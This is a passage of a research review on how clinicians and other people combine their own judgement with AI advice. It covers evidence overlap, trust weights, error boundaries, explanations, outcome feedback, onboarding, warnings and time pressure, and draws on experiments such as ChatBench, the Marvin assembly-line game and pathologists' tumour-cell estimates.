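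accuracy of the pair = Φ( (H + wT) / √(2 × (H + w²T + 2wλT)) )

The numerator measures evidence that points the right way, and the denominator measures random error. Overlap appears only in the denominator. A misleading cue that both the operator and the AI have seen enters the sum twice, and the operator doesn't know it.

An operator with a capability of 1 scores 76.0% alone. With an overlap of 0.9 and a trust weight of 1, a weak tool (capability 0.1, 59% alone) lowers her score to 75.4%. A better tool (capability 0.2, 62% alone) lowers it further, to 75.2%, because it adds more evidence that she counts twice and very little that is new. If she halves her trust weight for the better tool, her score rises to 75.8%, still slightly below what she scores alone.

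The pair's accuracy in this example falls to about 75.1% and then rises as the tool improves. The pair beats the operator once the tool's own accuracy reaches about 73.6%, but the tool beats the pair once its accuracy exceeds about 76.8%. Complementarity, where the pair beats both partners, is possible only between those two tool accuracies. If the overlap is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the pair beats both partners with any tool up to about 81.6% accurate. For a given tool, reducing the overlap may therefore help more than adjusting the operator's behaviour.

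In this model, a lower trust weight protects the operator from a weak, repetitive tool but makes her waste more of what a strong one offers. If she neglects overlap, a weight slightly below 1 can be better than 1, because the extra scepticism partly offsets her double counting.

These losses are small, less than one percentage point in the example. Even an ideal operator would gain only about 0.03 of a point from the tool with a capability of 0.2, so the practical recommendation would be to leave it off. In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, the same group (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) show more generally that the effect of advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. An ideal user can ignore useless advice, so extra information never harms her, but a real user can lose accuracy whenever the penalty is larger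 than the value.

Some evidence suggests that experts make both mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and also neglected how much those predictions depended on information the radiologists already had. If the model is right, correcting only the low weight could lead them to double count more of that information.

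### What the model found in real answers

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a dataset of online workers' answers to multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, then answered again after talking to either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

With AI help, the workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. But workers using GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. Workers using Llama reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

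The correction conditions account for these gaps exactly. Workers using GPT-4o ended up right in 51 cases where it was wrong, and wrong in 89 cases where it was right. For workers using Llama, the figures were 74 and 66.

Kong and colleagues estimated the trust weight at 0.285, so the workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. To see how much this reduced accuracy, they simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's whenever the two differed. The rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, it chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points to 87.7%, still below that of GPT-4o alone.

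With Llama, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The workers had read Llama's reasoning and could apparently spot some errors that a rule based on confidence and past accuracy missed. So the workers followed the AI too little on average, but some of their rejections reflected knowledge that a simple instruction to trust it more would have discarded.

The estimates of overlap are much less certain. One method, based on workers' confidence, gave 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama. Another, based on how many people got each question right unaided, gave 0.07 and 0.13, which reverses the order. The two methods also give different results for how well the workers allowed for the overlap, although Kong and colleagues could rule out that workers ignored it completely.

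The harmful double counting in the worked example probably didn't occur in ChatBench. In the model, an operator who ignores overlap can be less accurate with a tool than alone only if λ is greater than 1 − w/2. With a trust weight w of 0.285, that limit is about 0.86, far above both sets of estimates. ChatBench is good evidence that people underweight advice, but harm from overlap remains a theoretical possibility.

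The model also simplifies a great deal by assuming a yes-or-no question with even odds, normally distributed evidence, and an operator who gives all the tool's advice the same weight. The ChatBench questions, however, had four options. For most of the answers analysed, the AI was always right or always wrong when asked the same question repeatedly, so its evidence could be measured only crudely. The participants were online workers rather than experts, and both AI models are well behind those of late 2026. The fixed weight is perhaps the most serious simplification, because an operator who knows where her tool fails would give its advice more weight on some scans than on others.

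### Tools that make different mistakes

Overlap matters because partners who share evidence tend to make the same errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person must know about those errors to safely use an AI whose accuracy on her task is uncertain. Their standard for safe use is augmentation, a guaranteed improvement on her own forecast.

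They assume that she knows the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum connection with the truth. If its errors are unrelated to hers, or tend to go in the opposite direction, she can always improve her forecast by moving it a little towards the AI's. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, she can count on a gain only when

shared error < (AI's minimum connection with the truth) × (share of noise in her own judgement)

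where covariances measure the shared error and the connection with the truth. An expert whose own judgement contains little noise has a small number on the right-hand side, so even a modest amount of shared error removes the guarantee. She might still gain from the AI, but she can't be sure of it without learning how accurate it is.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22. Several ways of prompting the AI to think differently from people reduced the correlation, but only an instruction to reason as a contrarian made it negative, and only on the social science experiments.

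The contrarian forecasts were less accurate on their own, with an average squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.029 for the AI's ordinary forecasts. But combining them with the human forecasts reduced the error of the best human-only prediction by about 6%, while using the AI's ordinary forecasts reduced it by about 3%. A hospital that picks a tool by how accurate it is on its own might similarly overlook one that would help its radiologists more. The gain was small, though, and a formula combined the forecasts, so no person had to decide how far to follow the AI.

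### Why no fixed rule is safe

If radiologists resolve disagreements with the tool badly, a hospital might prefer to use a formula. The radiologist and the tool could each give a probability that the scan shows a tumour, and software could average the two or follow whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such formula can guarantee that the pair will do better than either would alone.

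Even if both partners are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that exactly 80% of the scans to which a partner gives a probability of 80% show a tumour, and so on for every other probability, any fixed rule that turns their two probabilities into a yes or no will in some situations be less accurate than the worse partner, unless it follows the same partner practically every time. The only real exception is that the rule can also follow the other partner when that partner gives 0% or 100%, because a calibrated partner who is completely certain is never wrong.

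An invented example shows how two calibrated readers can mislead a sensible rule. Among 17 scans, the probabilities of a tumour are as follows.

| Number of scans | Truth | Radiologist | Tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | tumour | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | tumour | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Of 17 scans, the radiologist gives five a 40% chance of showing a tumour, and two of them do. The tool gives 15 an 80% chance, and 12 of them do, so both are calibrated. The radiologist gets 15 scans right and misses two tumours. The tool gets 14 right because it raises three false alarms. Averaging their estimates produces the same three false alarms and also gets 14 right.

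If we add 17 more scans on which the two swap roles, each partner alone gets 29 of the 34 right. Averaging their judgments gets 28 right, and so does following the more confident partner.

The tool's 80% estimate is accurate across all the scans that receive it, but wrong on every one of those scans that the radiologist rates at 40%. The choice between them depends on how their answers are related, which calibration doesn't capture because it describes each partner separately.

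Following whichever partner is certain, and otherwise the radiologist, would get 31 right, more than either partner alone. Peng and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which one partner makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. This is safe only if the partner who steps in really is certain. A confidence of 95% is not enough, because that figure may be far too high on the scans where the partners disagree.

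The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that averaging usually fails. It covers yes-or-no questions and counts every error equally. If the aim were to minimise squared error in the probabilities, the average would never do worse than the worse partner. A radiologist can also go beyond the two numbers by looking at the scan again or asking the patient a question. For this reason, Campagner and colleagues let the final decision in their own framework depend on the details of the case.

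A guarantee is possible with more information about how the two partners' answers relate. If their errors were independent, the standard results on combining votes would apply, but nobody can ensure independence when both are reading the same image. A record of past cases could be used instead, if it included the radiologist's answer, the tool's answer and the truth. In the example, such a record would show that the scan is healthy whenever one partner gives 40% and the other 80%, and anyone who knew this would get all 34 scans right.

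## How does knowing where the tool fails change the result?

Suppose a radiologist knows only that she is right on 76% of scans and her tool on 80%. Whenever they disagree, the tool is more likely to be right, so she should always follow it. Together they are then right on 80% of scans, the same as the tool alone. To do better, she needs to know something about the tool's error boundary, meaning which scans it tends to get wrong.

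Suppose ribs overlap the suspicious spot in 200 of her 1,000 scans. The tool is right on 720 of the 800 clear scans (90%) but only 80 of the 200 with overlapping ribs (40%), for a total of 800. She is right on 76% of both kinds. If she follows the tool on the clear scans and her own reading on the rest, together they get 720 + 152 = 872 right. That is 72 more than the tool alone, although neither she nor the tool reads scans any better than before.

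A rival tool might also be right on 800 scans, but with the same 80% accuracy whether or not ribs overlap. The same policy would then give 640 + 152 = 792 correct readings, so she would do better to follow the tool on every scan. A hospital that compared the two tools by overall accuracy would see no difference between them. But the first tool's overall accuracy could drop to about 73%, through more errors on clear scans, before she and the first tool together did worse than the rival tool alone.

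She should take over a group of scans only if she is more accurate on that group than the tool, so she also has to know where she makes mistakes herself. If she misreads scans with overlapping ribs as often as the tool does, knowing its error boundary won't help her with those scans.

### The assembly-line experiments

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the main early experiments on error boundaries. It describes a user's mental model as her own estimate of where the boundary lies. She has to build that estimate from the features she can see, which may not be the ones the AI uses.

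The participants, hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, played a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours came past, and the player had to decide whether each was defective. An AI called Marvin made a recommendation. The player could accept it, or press a "compute" button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

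The game defined defects at random, so nobody could become good at spotting them. Players could earn more only by learning when Marvin failed. A related paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), explains that such a task is artificial because a test in a real workplace might largely measure how much experience each expert had.

The payments also determined how sure a player needed to be. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns on average

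4p − 16(1 − p) cents

which is positive only when p is above 0.8. A player who accepted everything from an AI that was right 80% of the time would earn nothing on average.

Bansal and colleagues varied how simple Marvin's error boundary was. In some games Marvin failed on objects that fitted a single description, such as "red and square", and in others on objects that fitted either of two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They also varied how random the errors were. Marvin failed on every object that fitted the description, on 85% of them or on 70%. In the hardest version, it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that did not. Finally, they varied how many features of each object the player could see.

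Players earned less when they had two descriptions to learn. They also earned less as the number of visible features grew, because each failure then had more possible explanations. The share of players making the best choice rose towards 100% over the game when Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the description, but stayed near 50% when the failures were more random and also occurred on other objects.

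The payments may partly explain that last result. On objects outside the description, Marvin was then right 85% of the time, so accepting earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, and one failure cancelled the earnings from four successes. Even a player who knew the description perfectly had little to gain from using it. The experiment can't separate the difficulty of learning a fuzzy boundary from the smaller reward for learning it.

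One player learned through repeated mistakes that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. After a serious mistake, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles, but then repeatedly trusted it wrongly on small blue ones. After learning to override it on those too, the player got a small red circle wrong again, and only then realised that colour was irrelevant. The player made most of the wrong decisions in roughly the first 45 rounds.

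Bansal and colleagues call a mental model *over-fitted* if it is too narrow, like the belief about small red circles, and *over-generalised* if it is too broad, like a belief that Marvin fails on all small shapes. The two mistakes have opposite effects on reliance. A radiologist who has seen her tool fail behind the ribs of the left lung, and distrusts it only there, will follow it too readily on the right lung. If she instead concludes that it is bad at small spots in general, she will reject a lot of correct advice.

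Some features of the design probably made learning look easier than it is. The researchers discarded the lowest-performing quarter of workers to remove careless players, but some of those workers may have tried to learn the boundary and failed. The compute button was also always right, whereas a radiologist who overrules her tool may be wrong. In a hospital, a tool's failures might also depend on something she can't see, such as a scanner setting, so they could look random to her even if the boundary were perfectly sharp.

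Bansal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers should aim for simple, predictable errors, and that a small loss of accuracy can be worthwhile to get them. Few researchers have followed this up by comparing different error patterns. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a study from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, does so and notes how little earlier work there was.

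### Evidence from other tasks

Someone who knows where an AI fails can override it there and can sometimes prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of a research programme on explainable AI, describes a study built on a combat game. The researchers sabotaged the AIs to stop attacking in particular situations, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this made better choices about when to use the AI. They could also prevent the failure by moving their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant. Similarly, a radiologist who knew that overlapping ribs caused her tool to make errors might ask for an X-ray from another angle.

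In another game, played cooperatively with an AI, people who won more often had better estimates of what the AI could do, according to *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*. This is only a correlation, and good players may be better at both winning and judging the AI.

Telling people about an AI's weaknesses helped them in an experiment by Rieger and colleagues (2025), *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) cite that experiment in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, where they argue that such guidance should help most when the person and the AI are good at different kinds of cases.

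Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tried to explain a model's weaknesses automatically. Their model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, and was right 80% of the time. They trained a second, simpler model on the first one's successes and failures. It sorted people into groups and showed how often the first model was right about "similar individuals".

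The researchers recruited 272 members of the public to make the same predictions. A control group had no AI, and four other groups saw the AI's prediction. One of the four saw only the prediction, one also learned that the AI was 80% accurate overall, one also saw its confidence in each prediction, and one also saw its accuracy on similar people. Everyone did 10 practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each case whether they had been right.

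Participants who received any information about the AI's performance did better than those who received none. Confidence scores and the AI's accuracy on similar people both helped participants judge when to follow the AI, though accuracy on similar people seemed slightly more helpful. The study's design limited this advantage. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40 cases, and the researchers had chosen those cases so that the extra information gave a proper warning on 4 and false reassurance on the other 4.

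Finding an AI's weak spots is also difficult. The second model could tell the first one's successes from its failures only 66% of the time. But even flags this unreliable can improve the result. Suppose the second model flags 66% of the 200 scans that the radiologist's tool gets wrong and, mistakenly, 34% of the 800 that the tool gets right. The tool is right on 272 (67%) of these 404 flagged scans. If the radiologist decides the flagged scans herself with her usual 76% accuracy and follows the tool on the rest, together they get about 835 scans right, compared with 800 for the tool alone. The gain disappears if her accuracy on the flagged scans is below 67%, as it might be if the scans that are hard for the tool are also hard for her.

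### Knowing how a tool works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a course on how neural networks process images might leave a radiologist less aware of where her tool fails. In an experiment, the researchers asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Beforehand, some watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions.

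The participants who had seen the longer explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. However, they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters had more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people overconfident in it. The sample was small, and a pilot test with eight people had the opposite result, with 11% of the suggestions the better-informed group accepted being faulty, compared with 22% in the other group.

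The choice of mistakes may explain the result. The researchers planted the errors by hand, so people could not have predicted them from the explanation. Language models seldom misspell words, and an accurate account of how they work gives people no reason to check the spelling. Rismani and colleagues contrast this with research on adaptive cruise control, where drivers who understand how the system works are better at overriding it when it does something unsafe. Understanding the mechanism should help when the failures follow from it and the person can work out how. That is harder with a neural network, whose developers often discover its weak spots only by testing it.

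### Learning from feedback

The players in Bansal and colleagues' game learned Marvin's weaknesses because they found out after every decision whether its advice had been right. Most studies of AI advice don't give participants this feedback. Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, which had found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone. Only 10 of the studies told participants the right answer as they went along (outcome feedback). The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

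An earlier survey by Lai and colleagues, which Berger and colleagues cite, found feedback in an even smaller proportion of studies, 6 of 124. Without feedback, a participant can tell a good tool from a bad one only by her own judgement of each case, which the tool is supposed to improve.

Berger and colleagues then estimated how, with and without feedback, the pair compared to its better partner. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, where a positive figure means complementarity. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

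| Comparisons | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

The clearest result is that human-AI pairs did badly when people had explanations but no feedback. When people had both, the estimate is positive, but the interval includes zero and a moderate loss. The difference between these two conditions is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can see how cases turn out and learn from this which explanations to believe.

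That interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the 172 comparisons in which the AI gave explanations, only 24 also had feedback. These came from just four studies, whose tasks included predicting whether offenders would reoffend, classifying beer reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. Most importantly, none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback could have differed in other ways that made the human-AI pairs do better. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered to their analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This check can't account for differences that nobody recorded, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

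A study outside the 74, by Ahn and colleagues, looked at explanations and feedback together. Behzad and colleagues report that both had only modest effects on performance, and that information about accuracy significantly increased trust in the AI, while making the model easier to interpret did not reliably do so. The modest effects on performance are some reason to expect that a randomized test would find a smaller benefit than 0.60.

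Averages over a whole session may understate what people learn, because they include the early cases, when participants still know nothing about the tool. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, people gradually came to follow a better-performing AI more closely, but only when they had useful signals to learn from.

### Why hospitals teach slowly

In nearly all of the comparisons with feedback, participants received it after every case. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning, and a radiologist's feedback is often both. If she reports a possible tumour, the patient may have a biopsy weeks later, and the result may go to another doctor. By then she has read hundreds of other scans and may not remember what the tool advised. If she reports that a scan is normal, there may be no further test, and a tumour she missed could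 be found years later in another hospital, or never.

The problem is worse when misses are rare. In the earlier example, where there are 10 tumours in every 1,000 scans and the tool flags 90% of them, it misses one tumour per 1,000 scans. A radiologist would have to read many thousands of scans, and learn the true diagnosis for all of them, before she could see any pattern in the misses. She would learn much more about the tool's false alarms, because it would raise 99 of them over the same 1,000 scans.

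The feedback a radiologist gets is also one-sided. If she accepts a false alarm, the biopsy finds nothing and she may hear about it. But if she dismisses a correct one, she orders no biopsy and hears nothing unless the patient comes back ill, so she could dismiss good advice for years and believe she was right. Ordinary practice therefore exposes over-reliance on alarms more than under-reliance, even though rejecting correct advice was the larger fault in most of the clinical experiments described above.

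Performance feedback is central to Holstein and Satzger's theory of how people learn to work with AI. They propose that feedback helps people understand where their abilities and the tool's complement each other, while explanations of the tool's reasoning help them understand how it processes information. They leave these propositions for others to test. If they are right, explanations are a poor substitute for the feedback that hospitals lack, because each develops a different kind of understanding.

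### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation helps the radiologist judge whether the tool is right only if it looks different when the tool is wrong. Suppose her tool outlines the features that led it to flag a tumour. Over 1,000 scans it is right on 800, and she finds its explanation convincing on 720 of these (90%). If she also finds it convincing on 180 of the 200 scans where the tool is wrong (90%), the explanation doesn't help her tell right advice from wrong, because the tool is right 80% of the time whether or not she is convinced. Yet a convincing explanation may well make her more willing to agree, so she accepts more of the tool's advice, both right and wrong.

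If she finds only half of the wrong explanations convincing, the tool is right on 720 of the 820 scans with a convincing explanation (88%), but on only 80 of the 180 without one (44%). She could follow the tool on the first group, read the second herself, and expect about 857 right answers in all.

In the citation trial, a supporting citation made doctors accept more of an LLM's advice, whether it was right or wrong. That looks more like the case where explanations only persuade. An LLM can write fluent reasons for a false diagnosis as easily as for a true one, and a real citation can accompany a mistaken conclusion.

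In 2019, Bansal and colleagues also noted that many explanations describe how a system works but not when it will fail, and that checking an explanation may take as long as doing the task from scratch. If it does, a busy radiologist will probably either skip the explanation or accept it unchecked. Explanations can also be wrong, and Holstein and Satzger cite work by Spitzer and colleagues on how incorrect explanations distort people's mental models.

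*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports that explanations do help, and argues that people find it hard to validate a prediction if they can't see how the AI made it. This need not conflict with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found no benefit on average. If an explanation points to something the expert can check for herself, such as the part of an image that looks abnormal, she may recognise at once that the tool has mistaken a blood vessel for a tumour, because the image itself gives her feedback.

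In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that a tool could tell people which kinds of case it handles well and which it handles poorly. The article argues that this would be more useful than details of which inputs the AI weighed most heavily, which are often unhelpful or confusing. Where a tool gives its confidence, the article recommends "low", "medium" or "high", since people often have trouble using percentages. A plain statement of weaknesses would give the radiologist part of the error boundary, provided that someone had already identified those weaknesses.

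### Teaching people about failures in advance

Mozannar and colleagues have worked on *onboarding*, which teaches users the kinds of cases where a model fails before they begin to use it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who ran the experiment with bird photographs and hotel reviews, describe a similar approach in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Developers test the AI on many subgroups of cases to find out what it has learned, then write *behaviour descriptions* to tell users how well it performs on each subgroup. A description for the radiologist might be "right on 40% of scans where ribs overlap the spot".

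Onboarding can teach a new user where the tool fails faster than ordinary experience does. A hospital can collect 30 scans, some of them years old, in which the tool missed a tumour, and show them all to her in an afternoon. If the tool misses one tumour per 1,000 scans, she would have to read about 30,000 scans in ordinary work to see that many misses. During onboarding, she would also learn the right answer for every scan.

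A practice session made up mostly of failures could put users off the tool. Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* that several studies have found people follow an AI's advice less after seeing it fail at the start, and that this may turn into an excessive reluctance to use it. Practice cases should therefore probably include successes too, and users should know how common each kind of failure is in normal work. Behzad and colleagues kept the proportions realistic, with 2 errors in the 10 practice cases. This avoids giving a false impression of the tool's overall accuracy, but two errors are hardly enough to show users a pattern in where it fails.

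Users' knowledge of where a tool fails may also go out of date, because an update can change which cases it gets wrong. Users may wrongly apply what they learned about one tool to another.

Giving a general warning takes much less effort than onboarding. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments that simulated medical diagnosis. Participants sorted images of tissue as healthy or diseased, according to whether light or dark cells were more common. They sorted 60 images with an AI's recommendations and then 25 without. The AI made only one kind of mistake for each participant, either calling healthy tissue diseased or calling diseased tissue healthy.

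In the first experiment, people told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its wrong advice than people told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. Earlier work by Kim and Song found no difference between these wordings, so the effect may depend on the task. In the second experiment, a general message that AI systems can make errors and have biases also gave some protection against wrong advice. The third experiment added a group without AI, which made fewer errors than the people who used it, even those who had been warned.

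None of these messages explained which way the AI's errors went. A warning that an AI is sometimes wrong gives people reason to doubt all of its advice a little, including the correct advice. That may have been harmless in this task, which people can do well unaided, but it could easily backfire with clinicians who already reject too much advice. Describing the error boundary would show them where to trust the tool more as well as where to trust it less.

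Vicente and Matute mainly wanted to know what happened after the AI was gone. People who had worked with it tended to keep making the same kind of mistake on their own, and the warnings reduced this tendency but didn't reliably eliminate it. Something similar may happen in hospitals. They describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, apparently because they had picked up its criteria. A radiologist who picks up her tool's criteria in this way will make more of the same errors as the tool, and her own reading will be a less useful check on it.

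## What does workload do to the way experts use advice?

A radiologist may know which scans her tool reads badly but have no time to recheck them. Her workload can change how far she follows the tool's advice, and the tool can also increase or reduce her workload. Researchers study the first effect by varying workload and observing how people use the advice, and the second by adding or removing the tool and measuring workload.

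### Weight of advice

Some diagnostic judgements are numbers, which show how far advice moved a person as well as whether it did. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist, a doctor who examines tissue under a microscope, estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. After seeing an AI's estimate of 60%, she revises hers to 50%. Her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40% and 1 if she had adopted the AI's figure. If she had gone down to 35%, it would be −0.25, because she would have moved away from the advice. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

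Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a version that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the pathologist moved by that distance plus the distance between her final estimate and the advice. The two versions agree whenever her final estimate is between her first estimate and the advice. But if she goes down to 35%, the second version gives 5 / (5 + 25), or about 0.17, so it scores a move away from the advice as a small move towards it.

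According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice. General practitioners who judged cancer risk with an algorithm moved 54% of the way. Moving halfway is reasonable if the adviser is as good as the person and makes independent errors.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test works only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour and miss a mutation.

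Most of the experts had more than 15 years of experience. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image for half of the set. The AI was a working model, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
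|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Right judgements overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI made the experts more accurate on average. The time limit made them less accurate when they worked alone. It seemed to reduce their accuracy less when they had the AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

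To count overturned judgements, the researchers checked whether each estimate put the sample on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 consultations (7%), an expert whose own answer was right switched to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice (reliance pattern 100). In 29 others, right advice corrected a wrong answer. On this yes-or-no question, the advice changed nine more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. The 7% is a share of all consultations, including those where the advice was right, so it doesn't show how often the experts resisted wrong advice.

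Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent. It did seem to make them worse, since the average error in the overturned cases was 8 points larger. But there were only 19 such cases in each condition, and their errors varied so widely that the difference could easily be chance.

The better evidence is that the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant change. If the AI's figure is 20 points away from the expert's, the expert moves about 1.2 points further towards it. A separate statistical model, which estimated how much the AI's figure contributed to the final one, gave a similar rise, from 0.41 to 0.48.

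Some of this rise may come from ordinary inconsistency in the experts' estimates. Experts rarely give exactly the same figure twice for the same image, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI. Suppose an expert ignores the AI's figure of 60%, but happens to estimate 40% in the first round and 45% in the second. Her weight of advice would be 0.25. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which could raise the measured weight even if reliance on the AI didn't change. Inconsistency may also account for some of the 38 reversals.

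### Relying more can be the right response

Even if the experts did follow the AI more under time pressure, they may have been right to. The countdown made their own estimates worse and left the AI's unchanged. When two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate way to combine them gives the advice this weight:

ideal weight = (expert's typical error)² / ((expert's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²)

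If the AI's typical error is 13.6 points, the same as that of an expert with no time limit, the ideal weight on its advice is 0.50. When the time limit raises the expert's error to 15.3 points, the ideal weight rises to 0.56. The experts actually increased their weight by the same amount, 0.06. If the AI's typical error were 10 or 20 points, the ideal increase would be about 0.05.

This calculation is rough because the errors of experts and AI on the same image are unlikely to be fully independent. But it shows that relying more on advice under pressure is not necessarily over-reliance. A study of over-reliance has to show that people followed more wrong advice than their own reduced accuracy justified.

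The pathologists were also selective. They gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference probably overstates their selectivity, because a second look at an image they had judged badly would tend to bring them closer to the truth, and therefore to good advice, even without the AI. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* gave right advice only slightly more weight than wrong advice.

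Rosbach and colleagues sorted the experts into four groups by experience, from under 5 years in the field to over 15. Each step up in experience lowered the weight of advice by about 0.06, the same amount that the time limit added.

The researchers acknowledge that a countdown poorly reproduces the pressure of a busy workday. Pathologists usually feel pressed because many samples are waiting, and they can choose which ones to rush. Radiologists also deal with phone calls and other interruptions, which take up memory as well as time.

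### Time pressure and difficulty in the laboratory

The effect of time pressure may depend on whether people see an AI's advice before or after giving their own first answer. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave members of the public logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. Some people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, some saw them only after giving a first answer, some had no AI, and some had a random mix of these three arrangements.

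In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation immediately over-relied on it more and answered faster than people in the other arrangements. These differences did not appear without time pressure.

Swaroop and colleagues explain this by *anchoring*. People start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, but they stop adjusting sooner when short of time. If the AI's answer comes first, a hurried person's final answer stays close to it. By the same reasoning, people who first commit to their own answer might stay closer to that when hurried, but the evidence for this is mixed. Cao and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues cite, studied people who answered before seeing the advice and found that time pressure raised or lowered reliance on it, depending on the task and when the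 pressure began.

The pathology experiment fits the anchoring account, because the AI's estimate was on the screen from the start of the second round. A radiologist also sees the AI's output from the start if her tool draws its boxes before she opens the scan.

Habits formed under time pressure may also last after it ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the clock on and off every five minutes. People who began without the clock changed their behaviour when it appeared, but once they had worked under pressure, their behaviour stayed much the same after the clock was gone. If this also happens in hospitals, comparing a doctor's busy and quiet hours would underestimate how much the busy hours change her behaviour.

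Load can come from the decision itself as well as from time pressure. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) measured this load by recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) summarise this line of research in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, reporting that people could often rely on an AI appropriately when decisions were easy, but over-relied on it much more when decisions were hard.

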